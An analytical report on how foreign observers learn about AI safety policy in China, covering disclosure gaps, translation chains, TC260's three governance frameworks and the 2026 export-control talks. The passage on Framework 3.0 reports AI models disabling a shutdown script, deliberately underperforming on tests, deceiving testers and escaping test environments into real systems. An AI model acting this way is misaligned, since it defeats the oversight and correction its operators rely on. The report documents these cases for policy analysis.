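# How outsiders track AI safety work in China, and what their sources miss

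## What observers look for and how the information reaches them

Chinese and American companies build most of the world's leading AI models, so governments, researchers and journalists outside China want to know what Chinese institutions do to keep China's models from causing harm. Few of them can watch directly, and many do not read Chinese. They depend on official documents, news reports, company disclosures, translations and tests of the models, and on a small number of specialists who put these together. How well they understand this work depends partly on what they are looking for, because "AI safety activity" can mean at least four things: what officials say, what rules require, what researchers publish, and what companies do before and after they release a model.

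### Statements, rules, research and conduct

Official statements are the easiest source to find. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control", according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, traced the phrase in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024). He followed it from ethical norms that an expert committee of the science ministry issued in 2021 to a diplomatic initiative that Xi introduced in October 2023. Observers can learn more from the phrase's rise from a committee to the head of the Communist Party than from its repetition in 2026.

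Observers also look at rules, only some of which are binding. A company must file a model with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of AI services, before legally launching it (China Media Project, *How China Sees AI Safety*, 2025). The AI Safety Governance Framework, which the national cybersecurity standards committee TC260 has updated every September since 2024, is voluntary. But within four months of the first version, TC260 had drafted a plan of the technical standards needed to carry it out (Sheehan and Singer, *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, 2025). Even a binding rule shows only what a company is supposed to do. In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, Singer and Sheehan (2025) judged many provisions of China's earlier algorithm rules too vague to enforce, including a duty to "actively transmit positive energy".

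Sheehan found in 2024 that university groups wrote much of China's technical research on frontier AI safety and that the leading AI companies published relatively little. A growing number of papers is good evidence of what academics work on, but the number could grow without any company changing how it tests its products.

The fourth thing observers look for is company conduct, meaning which tests a developer runs before release, what result would make it delay, which safeguards it builds in, and how it responds when someone finds a fault afterwards. Observers worried about frontier risk (severe harm from the most capable models, such as help with biological attacks or loss of human control) usually want this information. It is also the hardest of the four to see from outside, so observers often use one of the other three as a proxy.

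Observers disagreed about a set of AI safety commitments that a group of Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei, signed in December 2024. The commitments proposed a testing system for models. Scott Singer of Carnegie saw in them "a surprising consensus" on safeguards among leading developers in China and the United States. China Media Project, a group that studies Chinese media and political language, objected, pointing to a generative AI standard on which ten of the signatories had given input. The standard requires developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, update it every month, and guard against 31 risks, with violations of "core socialist values" listed first. Sources also differ on the number of signatories. China Media Project counts seventeen, while Singer and Sheehan count sixteen.

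The objection is fair about what the signatories may have understood by "safety". But it cites a rule in response to a promise, and neither shows what the companies did. China Media Project also asked three Chinese chatbots a question about Uyghur cultural exchange programmes, and two replied with stock statements about government policy. The replies are evidence of conduct, but only on political content. None of this is evidence of whether any signatory tested a model for help with biological weapons before releasing it.

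### The word *anquan*

Part of that quarrel comes from the word *anquan* (安全), which covers both "safety" and "security". It appears twice on the cover of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), where the official English translates it as "Safety" in the title and as part of "Cybersecurity" in the committee's name. Sheehan explains that in writing about AI, the word can refer to catastrophic risks, the protection of models against hackers, or control of politically sensitive content. He writes "safety/security" where the meaning is unclear. Context sometimes makes it clear. When the Party leadership called in July 2024 for a system to oversee AI *anquan*, it listed this alongside food and drug safety and biosafety, and discussed AI-generated content in a separate section. Sheehan concluded that the leadership meant large-scale threats to public safety.

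Any count of Chinese "AI safety" documents therefore depends on how the counter reads the word. CSET's *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, describes China's national standards for generative AI as "safety- and security-related" and attributes them to the leadership's concern about output that the Party finds objectionable. AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the research group Concordia AI, called the first of them standards on AI "security" and noted that they deal with current harms rather than emerging frontier risks. A count of every document that uses the Chinese term will include these standards and a count of documents on frontier risk will not, but both totals can be published under the heading "AI safety".

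### The bodies under observation

| Body | Party, state or private | Role |
|---|---|---|
| CAC | Party and state at once | Main regulator of AI services; drafts rules and receives developers' filings |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) | State | Industry ministry; co-signs AI rules with the CAC |
| TC260 | State | Cybersecurity standards committee; issues the AI Safety Governance Framework |
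| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | State, under MIIT | Think tank that also tests AI models |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | State-affiliated | Research laboratory that publishes much technical safety work |
| China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) | State-backed network of institutions | Presents itself as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes |
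| Alibaba | Private | E-commerce and cloud group; Qwen models |
| ByteDance | Private | Developer of TikTok; Doubao models |
| Tencent | Private | Owner of WeChat; Hunyuan models |
| Baidu | Private | Search company; Ernie models |
| DeepSeek | Private | Start-up linked to the hedge fund High-Flyer; R1 and later models |
| Moonshot | Private | Start-up; Kimi models |
| Z.AI | Private, with shares listed in Hong Kong | Formerly Zhipu AI; GLM models |
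| MiniMax | Private | Developer of language and video models |
| StepFun | Private | Start-up; Step models |

The middle column simplifies how these bodies are organised. The CAC has a state agency's name, but Sheehan calls it the Communist Party's main internet regulator. On paper, TC260 belongs to the national standards administration, but Sheehan and Singer describe it as one of the organisations under the CAC. Sheehan (2023) writes in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* that the CAC often borrows experts from think tanks attached to other ministries when it drafts a regulation, and brings those ministries in as co-signatories at the end. The bodies also compete for influence. In *China x AI Reference list*, Wagner, Siddiqui, Godek and colleagues (2025) advise caution with any source that claims "China does X".

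Some of the same people hold positions in several of the institutions that outsiders follow. TC260 now has a working group on AI safety. AI Safety in China reported in 2026 that its chair is Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, and that its vice-chairs include Wei Kai of CAICT and an official from a research institute of the police ministry. If TC260, the laboratory and CAICT all warn of the same risk around the same time, the warnings may reflect the views of three institutions or of one small group of people.

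The state is also involved in some private companies. During the regulatory campaign of 2020 to 2022, state entities took board seats at some technology companies. Singer and Sheehan write that by 2025 provincial officials were reportedly screening investors before they could meet DeepSeek's leadership, and that some of its staff had reportedly handed in their passports. A company in that position may have reasons to stay quiet about its safety work that are unrelated to how much it does.

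### From an internal act to a foreign reader

Information about an event inside a Chinese ministry or laboratory usually goes through several steps before someone abroad forms an opinion about it. Someone records the event, and an authority or a company publishes all or part of the record. An outsider finds it, someone translates it, and someone else compiles it with other items in a newsletter, database or report. Finally, an analyst interprets it.

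News of Framework 3.0 passed along this chain in nine days. TC260 released it on 14 September 2026 at the opening of a national cybersecurity week, and that evening Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reposted the announcement from the CAC's account on WeChat, the Chinese messaging platform. The second half of the document was a full English version, so foreign readers did not have to wait for a translation. A day later, a Foreign Ministry spokesman mentioned the framework when asked about American warnings on AI. An Indian news agency carried his remarks, which appeared in ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). On 23 September, AI Safety in China published a brief on what the framework meant for the coming summit between Xi and President Trump.

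Outsiders see much less of a developer's own safety assessment. China's rules require providers of certain algorithms to tell the regulator how they trained them and on which datasets, and to complete what Sheehan translates as an "algorithm security self-assessment report" (the word is *anquan* again). The public gets only a limited version of the filing. Outsiders can count filings, and Singer and Sheehan report 238 generative AI services for 2024, up from 64 for 2023, but the totals don't show how thoroughly any developer tested or what it found.

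Information also gets lost after publication, when newspapers run different versions of the same report. At least two newspapers carried the Reuters report on Xi's speech. In Hong Kong, The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reported that China had begun drafting a mandatory national standard for the safety of AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The version in Singapore's The Straits Times left this out. It also described a document on agents that the CAC and other agencies issued in May 2026 as "guidelines", while The Standard's version called it "rules". Someone who read only one version would get a different idea of how binding Chinese policy on agents is than someone who read the other.

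A document's value as evidence can depend on whom it was written for. Sheehan and Singer asked whether TC260 wrote version 2.0 of its framework for foreigners or for Chinese officials and developers. They reasoned that a document for foreigners should be read first as diplomacy, while one for a domestic audience is more likely to reflect real thinking and to forecast regulation. The official English translation suggested a foreign audience. But the framework was released at a thoroughly domestic event, a week before a United Nations meeting that would have offered a foreign audience, which suggested a domestic one, as did the first version's record of producing Chinese standards. They concluded that the audience was, "on balance", mainly domestic, though people who cite this conclusion tend to omit the qualification.

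Some information reaches observers in fewer steps. An unnamed official can tell a reporter about a meeting that left no public record. Foreign laboratories can test an open-weight model without involving its developer, because anyone can download and run the model's parameters.

### Selection effects

The framework and the self-assessment suggest that the chain loses some kinds of items more often than others, which would make observers' sample biased as well as small. A selection effect is an error that arises when what observers see differs systematically from what they miss.

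To illustrate the size of the problem, suppose that Chinese institutions take 100 AI safety measures in a year. Twenty are public-facing, such as speeches, pledges and frameworks. The other eighty are internal, such as a test before a release, a postponed launch or a regulator's phone call to a company. Each percentage in the table is the share of the row above that remains. All these numbers are invented, and the percentages are not the publication rates that researchers have measured for some official documents.

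| Step | Public-facing acts left | Internal acts left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The act takes place | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Someone records it | 20 (100%) | 60 (75%) | 80 |
| The record becomes public | 20 (100%) | 6 (10%) | 26 |
| An outsider discovers it | 16 (80%) | 3 (50%) | 19 |
| Someone translates it | 12 (75%) | 2 (67%) | 14 |
| A compiler includes it | 9 (75%) | 1 (50%) | 10 |

In this imaginary year, ten acts reach the foreign reader, and nine of them are public-facing. A representative sample of ten would include only two public-facing acts. The reader could reasonably infer that AI safety in China is nearly all talk, even though four-fifths of it is internal. Better translation would not help much, because 54 of the 79 internal acts that never reach the reader are lost at the publication stage.

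The sample is a poor guide to a company's internal conduct, good or bad. The hidden part is not necessarily reassuring, because the same filter also removes tests that the company ran badly and tests whose results it ignored.

Observers can also misread trends. Suppose that two internal acts appear in the newsletter the next year instead of one. Companies may have doubled their internal work from 80 acts to 160, or they may have done the same amount as before while the share of records that became public rose from 10% to 20%. An observer who does not know the publication rate cannot tell which happened.

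## Official documents: what is published and what is withheld

Researchers found that the State Council, China's cabinet, and its General Office published between half and three-quarters of their main policy documents in 2022, depending on the type of document and how they were counted. These figures are averages across all the subjects the cabinet deals with. They don't cover the CAC, which has different obligations.

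### What the disclosure rules cover

China's Open Government Information regulations have applied nationwide since 2008. They require government bodies to publish a fairly broad range of information without being asked, and they let citizens request more. In *The Increasing Challenge of Obtaining Information from Xi's China*, a report for the Berlin think tank MERICS, Brussee and von Carnap (2024) judged the regulations more restrictive than those of most European countries.

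The most important restriction for AI is that the regulations bind administrative organs but not Party organs, and Brussee and von Carnap place the CAC among the Party organs. The Party has its own disclosure regulations, but they are far more limited. On this reading, MIIT, as a ministry, has a legal duty to publish, but the CAC, the main regulator of AI services, does not. The CAC still chooses to publish a good deal, including the full text of TC260's Framework 3.0, which it hosts on its website. But a reader who finds no CAC document on a subject can't infer that the CAC has done nothing about it. The regulations also don't cover public universities, which produce much of China's technical safety research.

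Bodies that must publish may still withhold anything about work processes or internal procedures. This exemption covers most of what an observer would need to reconstruct a decision, such as reports to superiors and requests for instructions. A 2021 directive instructed authorities to "speak with a uniform voice" to the outside. The remaining exemptions are vague and hard to challenge, and state secrecy law keeps further material from being published. Chinese legal scholars have found agencies reaching opposite conclusions about what counts as a "work secret", so two ministries with identical files might publish different amounts.

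Officials disclose information mostly to show businesses which rules to follow, expose corruption, and strengthen the government's legitimacy. If the public record contains no binding rule on some frontier risk, there probably isn't one that companies in general must follow, because a rule that companies can't read is of little use to the regulator. This inference doesn't cover private instructions to particular companies. Observers can also infer almost nothing from the absence of any public record of officials discussing that risk.

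Official priorities have also shifted since Xi popularised the slogan "disclosure as the norm, nondisclosure as the exception" in 2014. The State Council's disclosure plan for 2022 stressed confidentiality reviews and warned about leaks of "sensitive information", a wider category than state secrets. In 2023 the State Council dropped the slogan from its working regulations and, for the first time since 2012, published no disclosure plan.

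### Estimating how much is missing

Vincent Brussee, one of the two MERICS authors, also did a larger academic study alone. Between 2021 and 2023, his software collected about 310,000 policy documents and related texts from over 80 official websites of national and provincial Party and state bodies. He then looked for traces of documents missing from this collection.

The first kind of trace is the serial number. A Chinese authority numbers its policy documents as it issues them, so if numbers 5 and 7 are public and number 6 is not, number 6 is probably being withheld. The difficulty is at the end of the year, because nobody outside can see how many documents followed the last public one. Brussee estimated this with a formula from the "German tank problem", named after the Allied statisticians who estimated German tank production in the Second World War from the serial numbers on captured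 tanks. If *m* is the highest number seen and *k* is how many documents an observer has seen, the estimated total *N* is:

N = m(1 + 1/k) − 1

Suppose an observer finds documents 3, 8, 11, 17 and 20. Then *m* is 20, *k* is 5, and N = 20 × 1.2 − 1 = 23, so the authority published 5 of an estimated 23 documents, or 22%. Fifteen of the first twenty numbers are missing, an average of three before each document that did appear. If the gap after number 20 is also three, the total is 23.

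The formula assumes that the authority numbers its documents from 1, skips no numbers, and chooses which to publish effectively at random. The last assumption is doubtful. If the authority had issued forty documents and withheld everything from number 21 onwards, the observer would still estimate a total of 23, and the true publication rate would be 12.5%. The sample of five documents is also small, so even if all the assumptions hold, the estimate of 23 has a standard error of about 3.5.

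These problems matter less for the State Council than in the example, because so many of its documents are public. Once an observer can see more than half of the numbers, the formula adds less than one document to the highest number seen. The estimate is then almost entirely a count of the gaps, so its accuracy depends mainly on whether each missing number belongs to a real document or a clerk skipped it.

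Brussee found that the State Council published 88% of its most authoritative series in 2018, the peak year, and 54.5% in 2022. Its General Office published 88% of the equivalent series in 2020 and 75% in 2022. Publication of two lower-ranking series, which mostly deal with organisational matters, was erratic throughout. Among the provinces, Guangdong, Henan, Hubei and Shanghai all published less of their top-level series in 2022 than in any of the previous seven or more years, although these falls were small compared with the increase since 2008. Guangdong and Shanghai matter a good deal for AI because Tencent and Huawei have their headquarters in Guangdong, and Shanghai AI Laboratory is in Shanghai.

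### Finding out what the missing documents were about

A gap in the numbering doesn't show what the missing document is about, so Brussee used cross-references. Chinese officials routinely cite other policies by title, including unpublished ones. He extracted the cited titles, checked them against the published documents, and compared the words typical of published and unpublished titles.

Regulations, plans and guiding documents tended to be public, while reports, requests for approval and evaluations tended not to be. Documents with titles about daily life were published more often than those with titles about security, the Party or strategy. Documents were less likely to be published if their titles included "science and technology", "information technology" or the name of the science ministry. Publication of science and technology documents has also declined. Brussee dates the decline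 from 2014, while the MERICS report describes it as starting gradually after 2017.

The best-known missing document is the 14th Five-Year Plan for science, technology and innovation, which ran to 2025. The Ministry of Science and Technology had not released it when Brussee did his research, but local governments had cited it in their own policies since 2021. He attributes the secrecy to technological competition with the United States, and notes that an earlier strategy, Made in China 2025, had alarmed foreign governments. His explanation is plausible, but it is inferred from the plan's subject and timing because officials have not given their reasons.

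In Chinese AI policy, rules that chatbot companies have to obey should be relatively easy to find, while strategy documents and internal evaluations should be harder to find. The public record therefore probably overrepresents rules for companies and underrepresents the state's own plans and assessments. Neither study measured this separately for AI.

Researchers can't find a secret document through cross-references if nobody has cited it publicly. Brussee and von Carnap note that the military hardly appears in their data, so these studies can't show how much the armed forces have written about AI safety.

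These findings also make counts of policies over time less reliable. Peking University's legal database holds nearly 15,000 central documents from 2008 and only 2,610 from 1990. Some of that difference must reflect changes in what the government released, since national disclosure rules only took effect in 2008. Dividing by the total number of documents each year doesn't correct for this, because publication rose for some subjects and fell for others. AI's share of published policies could stay flat while its share of all policies grew, if officials were withholding more of the AI documents.

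### Why the two sets of figures differ

People quote figures from both the MERICS report and Brussee's own study, sometimes as if they were measurements of the same thing.

| | MERICS report | Brussee's own study |
|---|---|---|
| State Council publication rate, peak | 88% in 2015 | 88% in 2018 (top series only) |
| State Council publication rate, 2022 | 67.8% | 54.5% (top series only) |
| Links tested | 3,863 in July 2023 | Over 4,000 in October 2023 |
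| Links still working | 78% | 80.2% |
| Links lost to deliberate removal | 2% | 1.9% |

MERICS gives a single rate of 67.8% for State Council documents, while Brussee's study gives 54.5% for the top series and 75% for General Office documents. MERICS doesn't specify how it combined the series, but a mix of about one-third top-series and two-thirds General Office documents would turn Brussee's rates into the MERICS figure, so the two results are compatible. The 54.5% rate is the better guide to how open the State Council is about its weightiest decisions, and 67.8% is more suitable for describing its main output as a whole.

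Both link tests used documents from 2021 to find out how many disappear after publication. Brussee took 50 links from each website and checked the failed ones in the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine to find out why they had failed. About 10% of the links failed because the site would not load, and another 7.7% because the owner had rebuilt the site. When the housing ministry moved to a new site, for instance, it did not transfer an archive of local policies that included some early plans for the social credit system. Only 1.9% of the links led to documents that someone had individually deleted. More links worked in October than in July, which suggests that temporary faults explain part of the difference between the two studies.

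Brussee and von Carnap overstate their finding when they head their chart with the claim that 22% of policy documents "disappear" within two years. Half of those documents were on websites that they couldn't reach, although they tested at two different times, and they acknowledge that others may still be online at new addresses. In Brussee's own sample, deliberate deletion accounts for about one dead link in ten. A dead link to an AI policy is therefore more likely to be a website maintenance problem than censorship. That inference is less safe for controversial documents. After an online backlash, for example, some local authorities rushed to take down documents that had authorised them to blacklist people who skipped Covid tests.

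Readers abroad also can't open some government websites. MERICS tried 517 of them from nine places outside mainland China. On average, 74% loaded, 10% were down for everyone, 13% failed for other technical reasons such as bottlenecks on traffic into China, and 3% deliberately blocked foreign visitors. The failures mostly affected small local sites, so a researcher looking for a city's AI rules is more likely to run into them than one looking for a State Council policy.

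Both series of publication rates end in 2022, before TC260 published its three frameworks, and they can't show whether the science ministry has been more open about its planning for 2026 to 2030. The evidence since then is mostly anecdotal. MERICS's *Greater secrecy in science and tech makes China’s progress harder to decipher* reports that the ministry renamed many of its departments in January 2025, with the Department of Basic Research becoming "Department I". MERICS analyst Antonia Hmaidi takes this as a sign of growing secrecy. The new names make it harder to work out who is responsible for what, but the departments could be publishing as much as before.

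### The CNKI restrictions

In 2023 some foreign subscribers lost access to parts of the China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), a large database of Chinese academic work. The interruption was partial and, for at least one large subscriber, temporary, though people sometimes describe it as China closing its research to foreigners.

According to the California Digital Library's *Access Restored to CNKI Resources* (2024), the University of California lost access to several CNKI databases because of a Chinese government audit of the platform. The library, which manages the university's electronic collections, announced the suspension in April 2023. The suspension covered doctoral and master's theses, census data and statistical yearbooks. Access began to return in mid-March 2024, and the theses were fully available again by April. The audit did not affect the journal database, although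 CNKI temporarily withdrew some articles for a separate copyright review. Two of the restored databases moved to new web addresses, so old links to them stayed broken.

The reason for the restrictions is less certain. The Wall Street Journal reported that they were partly a response to papers by American think tanks that had alarmed Beijing. CSET, one of the think tanks the newspaper mentioned, had used CNKI in its research. It confirmed receiving notice of changes to its access in March, but its statement contains no evidence about Beijing's motive. Both accounts could be true, since officials could have ordered an audit because of the papers.

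In AI safety, outsiders lost access to research that students had written up only as theses. Someone at the University of California who counted Chinese theses on AI safety in late 2023 would have found a gap caused by the access restrictions, not by a change in what Chinese students were writing. Restrictions on company databases may matter more to people who track AI firms. Brussee and von Carnap list two such databases, Qichacha and Tianyancha, among the services that shut out foreign users.

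### Three versions of the AI Safety Governance Framework

Unusually, TC260 has published three frameworks on the same subject, a year apart, so observers can compare them and see what changed. Loss of control is a good test case because its treatment changed a great deal.

| Version | Loss of control among the risks | Loss of control among the principles |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2024 | Last item under "ethical risks", as something that might happen in future | Absent from all four principles |
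| 2.0, September 2025 | Future scenario now begins with a sudden leap in AI's intelligence | New principle on trusted application and preventing loss of control |
| 3.0, September 2026 | Unauthorised and deceptive behaviour listed as a safety risk of models themselves; escape from human control mentioned among the wider risks to society | Principle kept, with the behaviour of AI agents as a prominent concern |

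TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) has one sentence on the risk of AI acquiring resources, copying itself, becoming self-aware and, in the official English, "attempting to seize control from humans". The committee added countermeasures the following year. Sheehan and Singer found "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations, and an appendix that began with the need for humans to keep the final decision.

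By 2026 TC260 was also treating the problem as a present one. Its list of model safety risks includes systems that take permissions or outside resources without authorisation, deceive their testers, hide their abilities or refuse instructions. In a box, it cites industry reports of models that disabled a shutdown script and of others that deliberately did worse when they recognised a test. It also describes models that broke out of a test environment and into real systems to improve their scores. TC260 names no model or company, but the last case resembles the intrusion by OpenAI agents at the American company Hugging Face in July 2026, which The Straits Times mentions in its report on Chinese policy. If that is the source, TC260 included a foreign incident in an official Chinese document within about two months. TC260 adds in the preface that AI already shows signs of recursive self-improvement,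 and that people should watch whether its development outruns human control.

The comparison shows a change in what the committee was willing to publish, from a single sentence about a distant future to a set of observed behaviours with examples. A reader of version 3.0 alone would miss this change and could also mistake old material for new. *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a South Korean commentary in OhmyNews on the 2026 version, singles out a clause that treats foreign export controls as a safety risk inherent in AI, but TC260 had included almost the same clause in 2024.

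It is harder to tell how much priority the change implies, because the framework has expanded in every area, not only loss of control. Wen Yuheng, a Chinese law professor whom OhmyNews cites, sees the main theme of version 3.0 as the move to agents and robots that carry out tasks. The 2025 version already covered nearly thirty risks, and Sheehan and Singer could not tell how the Party ranked them. An institution can also list a risk without making it a high priority. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report by a major state-affiliated think tank that acknowledged loss of control but gave it medium-to-low priority, judging it unlikely in the near term.

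The texts don't show who argued for the changes either. Xinhua published a notice naming two of the bodies that helped draft version 3.0, the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's own data and technology support centre. OhmyNews puts the total at 26 organisations. The 2025 acknowledgements included Alibaba and Huawei. But lists of participants don't record who proposed which paragraph, who objected, or what they took out. The new material on loss of control could have come from a worried laboratory, a senior official, or drafters who had read foreign news coverage.

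Later commentary helps only a little. According to The Straits Times, an expert interpretation on the CAC's website explained that the principle added in 2025 was meant to guard against threats to human survival. Hong Yanqing, a professor at Beijing Institute of Technology, called the attention to extreme risks one of the most important updates in that version. Both are good evidence of how informed people in China understood the text, but neither records how it was drafted. The CAC may also have an institutional motive for the updates. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the CAC has been in no hurry to issue new binding law and keeps its influence through TC260's annual updates. If so, it has a reason to publish a fuller framework every September, whether or not anyone's opinion of the risks has changed.

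The largest gap concerns compliance. A voluntary framework doesn't show whether any developer has installed a circuit breaker. Observers can check whether its language reappears in documents with more force, though this doesn't happen automatically. *AI Policy in China*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, contrasts the first framework with a draft standard from a few months earlier that did not specify long-term risks. The speaker left open whether such risks would reach the final standards. But TC260 moved quickly on another part of version 2.0. Ten days after the release, it invited organisations to help draft a formal standard for grading AI risks.

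The joint guidelines on AI agents from May 2026 are closer to an instruction. The Straits Times reports that developers must improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents, and that the guidelines list "operational loss of control" among the security risks. That phrase could equally mean an agent that deletes the wrong files or one that resists being shut down. Someone tracking frontier risk should check which meaning is intended before counting its inclusion as progress on the 2024 warning.

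### What a company's filing reveals

The government gets some evidence of what companies do from the filings that developers make before launching a generative AI service. The public can see which company filed a service and a limited version of the filing. According to Sheehan, the regulator does not publish the training details or the self-assessment.

A Chinese citizen is unlikely to get the rest by asking. If MERICS is right that the disclosure regulations don't cover the CAC, citizens have no legal right to request the file from it.

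A public listing is therefore good evidence that a company went through the procedure, but weak evidence about frontier risk. Since the national standards mostly concern current harms, a developer could probably submit a complete assessment without testing whether its model helps with biological weapons or resists shutdown. If another developer ran both tests and gave the regulator the results, its public entry would look the same. Outsiders could tell the two apart only if the companies published their results or someone else tested the models.

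## Closed deliberation: leaks, unnamed sources and internal reports

Chinese officials argue about an AI rule long before they publish it, mostly through channels exempt from the disclosure regulations. Outsiders know roughly how these channels work but seldom learn what anyone says in them.

### Internal reports, expert advice and study sessions

*Neican* (内参, "internal reference") are reports that journalists, academics and think tanks write for officials instead of the public. Xinhua, the state news agency, produces the best-known series, and universities and research institutes also submit reports. Editors choose the ones they consider important and circulate them to leaders, with the most sensitive going to the fewest people. A leader may add a written comment, called a *pishi* (批示), which can amount to an instruction to a ministry. A worried scientist could prompt work on a new rule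 this way without leaving any public trace.

Most public evidence of internal reports comes from the writers' employers. Chinese universities treat a leader's comment on a report as an achievement, and some announce it on their websites, usually without the text of the report or the comment. These announcements help outsiders work out which institutions have the leaders' attention, but they are a poor guide to the debate itself because institutions don't announce the reports that leaders ignored.

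Officials also consult experts, and some of that advice is published. In May 2026 a group of Chinese legal experts held a roundtable on rules for open-source AI, and an official journal of the Supreme People's Court published a summary. According to *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, the participants proposed a simple filing for basic tools and security reviews for more advanced ones. They would bar the most sensitive frontier models from public release or restrict them to domestic use. The summary is good evidence that well-placed lawyers could discuss such a ban openly, but it doesn't show whether any minister was considering one.

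The Politburo, made up of the Communist Party's two dozen or so most senior leaders, regularly holds "collective study sessions" with an outside lecturer. It held sessions on AI in October 2018 and April 2025. Outsiders know these sessions through short official readouts from Xinhua. The 2025 readout named the lecturer, Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University, and noted that the members listened and held a discussion. Most of the rest summarized Xi's remarks. He spoke of unprecedented risks as well as opportunities, and called for systems to monitor the technology, warn of risks and respond to emergencies.

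Xinhua's readout left out the lecture, the members' questions and any disagreement. The Party journal *Qiushi* sometimes publishes a fuller version of Xi's speech months after a session, but not the discussion. Officials study readouts to learn the line they are supposed to follow, so a readout is strong evidence of that line. It is weak evidence of what the leaders worry about, because an hour on computer chips with one remark about risk could produce much the same readout as an hour on loss of control.

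### The export-control talks of July 2026

Reporters can learn about some closed deliberations from unnamed sources, but readers can rarely check what those sources say. The talks on AI export controls are an exception, because an official text followed about three months later.

In July 2026, Reuters reported that the Ministry of Commerce had led meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI during the previous month. Three people described discussions about restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. Two said that officials had discussed limits on open models as well as closed ones, and two said that the limits might apply only to future models. Only one said that officials had talked about making the leak or theft of AI technology an offence under national security law, and that person was also the only source for possible new limits on who could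 fund start-ups. Reuters could not learn how the restrictions would work, and it was unclear whether they would take effect.

The Financial Times published its own account on 21 July, citing two people involved in the discussions. Reuters summarised it in The Business Times' *China considers tighter export controls on AI models and chips* (2026). The ministry was reportedly asking companies how to stop Western buyers from acquiring Chinese technology and start-ups. It had also brought up possible limits on sending training data abroad, letting foreigners download model weights, and having foreign companies such as TSMC manufacture Chinese chip designs. The Financial Times reported that China would probably introduce any new controls in the next revision of its catalogue of technologies whose export it prohibits or restricts.

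Other outlets added little confirmation. Semafor's *China mulls curbing foreign access to its AI models* relayed the Reuters report, and Reuters could not immediately verify the Financial Times report. Reuters and the Financial Times had at most five sources between them, and fewer if they spoke to some of the same people. Some of those sources may have worked for the companies. The ministry was still weighing industry feedback, so a company that stood to lose foreign customers had a reason to publicise the plan.

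### What the ministry published in October

In the official notice of 16 October 2026, the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the technology export catalogue, and invited comments until 15 November (商务部, 2026). The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal counts six AI technologies whose export the ministries would ban and 17 that would need an export licence (JT&N, *技术出口目录修订（上篇）*, 2026).

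The bans and licences in China's October AI export controls were only a draft, so it is mostly wrong to say that China imposed the controls that month. The only part that took effect immediately requires exporters to register with the commerce ministry before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use there, or let its owner come under foreign control. The consultation had ended by the time the state newspaper Global Times published *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026) in November. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), dated 20 November, still treats the scope of the controls as unsettled. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), dated 3 December, also treats them as a proposal.

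| Claim in July | Reported by | October notice and the ministry's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry is consulting leading AI companies | Reuters (three people), Financial Times (two people) | Ministry confirms that it heard "main companies" beforehand but doesn't name them |
| Export catalogue is the likely vehicle | Financial Times | Correct |
| Limits on the most advanced models, including open ones | Reuters (two people), Financial Times | Largely correct, though with automatic licences for open-sourcing |
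| Limits may apply only to future models | Reuters (two people) | Roughly correct, since technology already in the public domain is exempt |
| Limits on foreign access to models | Reuters (three people) | Mostly absent: foreigners may still use the models through apps, websites and APIs |
| Limits on sending training data abroad | Financial Times | Different: controls on models trained on "core" or "important" data |
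| Limits on making Chinese chip designs abroad | Financial Times | Much softer: licences for design technology, automatic ones for manufacture abroad |
| Barriers to foreign acquisitions | Financial Times (two people) | Registration already compulsory when control passes to a foreign owner |
| National security offence for AI theft; limits on start-up funders | Reuters (one person) | Absent |

The biggest difference is over the word "access" in Reuters' July headline. Under the draft, a foreign business could still send queries to a Chinese model on Alibaba's servers, but it might have to wait for a licence to install a restricted model on its own servers abroad. Many readers of the headline would have expected businesses to lose both kinds of access. But Reuters was describing what officials had discussed, and they may have dropped the broader idea after companies objected, which makes the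 report very hard to prove wrong.

Only the two claims that each came from a single person have no counterpart in the notice. This would fit with single-source claims being less reliable, but two claims are too few to test the idea. Officials would also be unlikely to announce a new criminal offence or a rule on start-up funding in a trade catalogue, so either could still appear elsewhere.

The July reports also didn't mention compulsory registration, which ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) calls unprecedented for a draft revision of the catalogue, or the proposed ban on exporting AI with strong offensive cyber abilities, probably the item closest to frontier risk. Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, writes in his newsletter piece *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* that the criteria for the ban include high success rates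 at running malicious code, escaping from test environments and self-replication. The July sources talked about weights, chips and acquisitions, which affect a company's business most directly. If they came from the companies, they may have passed on the part of the agenda that mattered to their employers.

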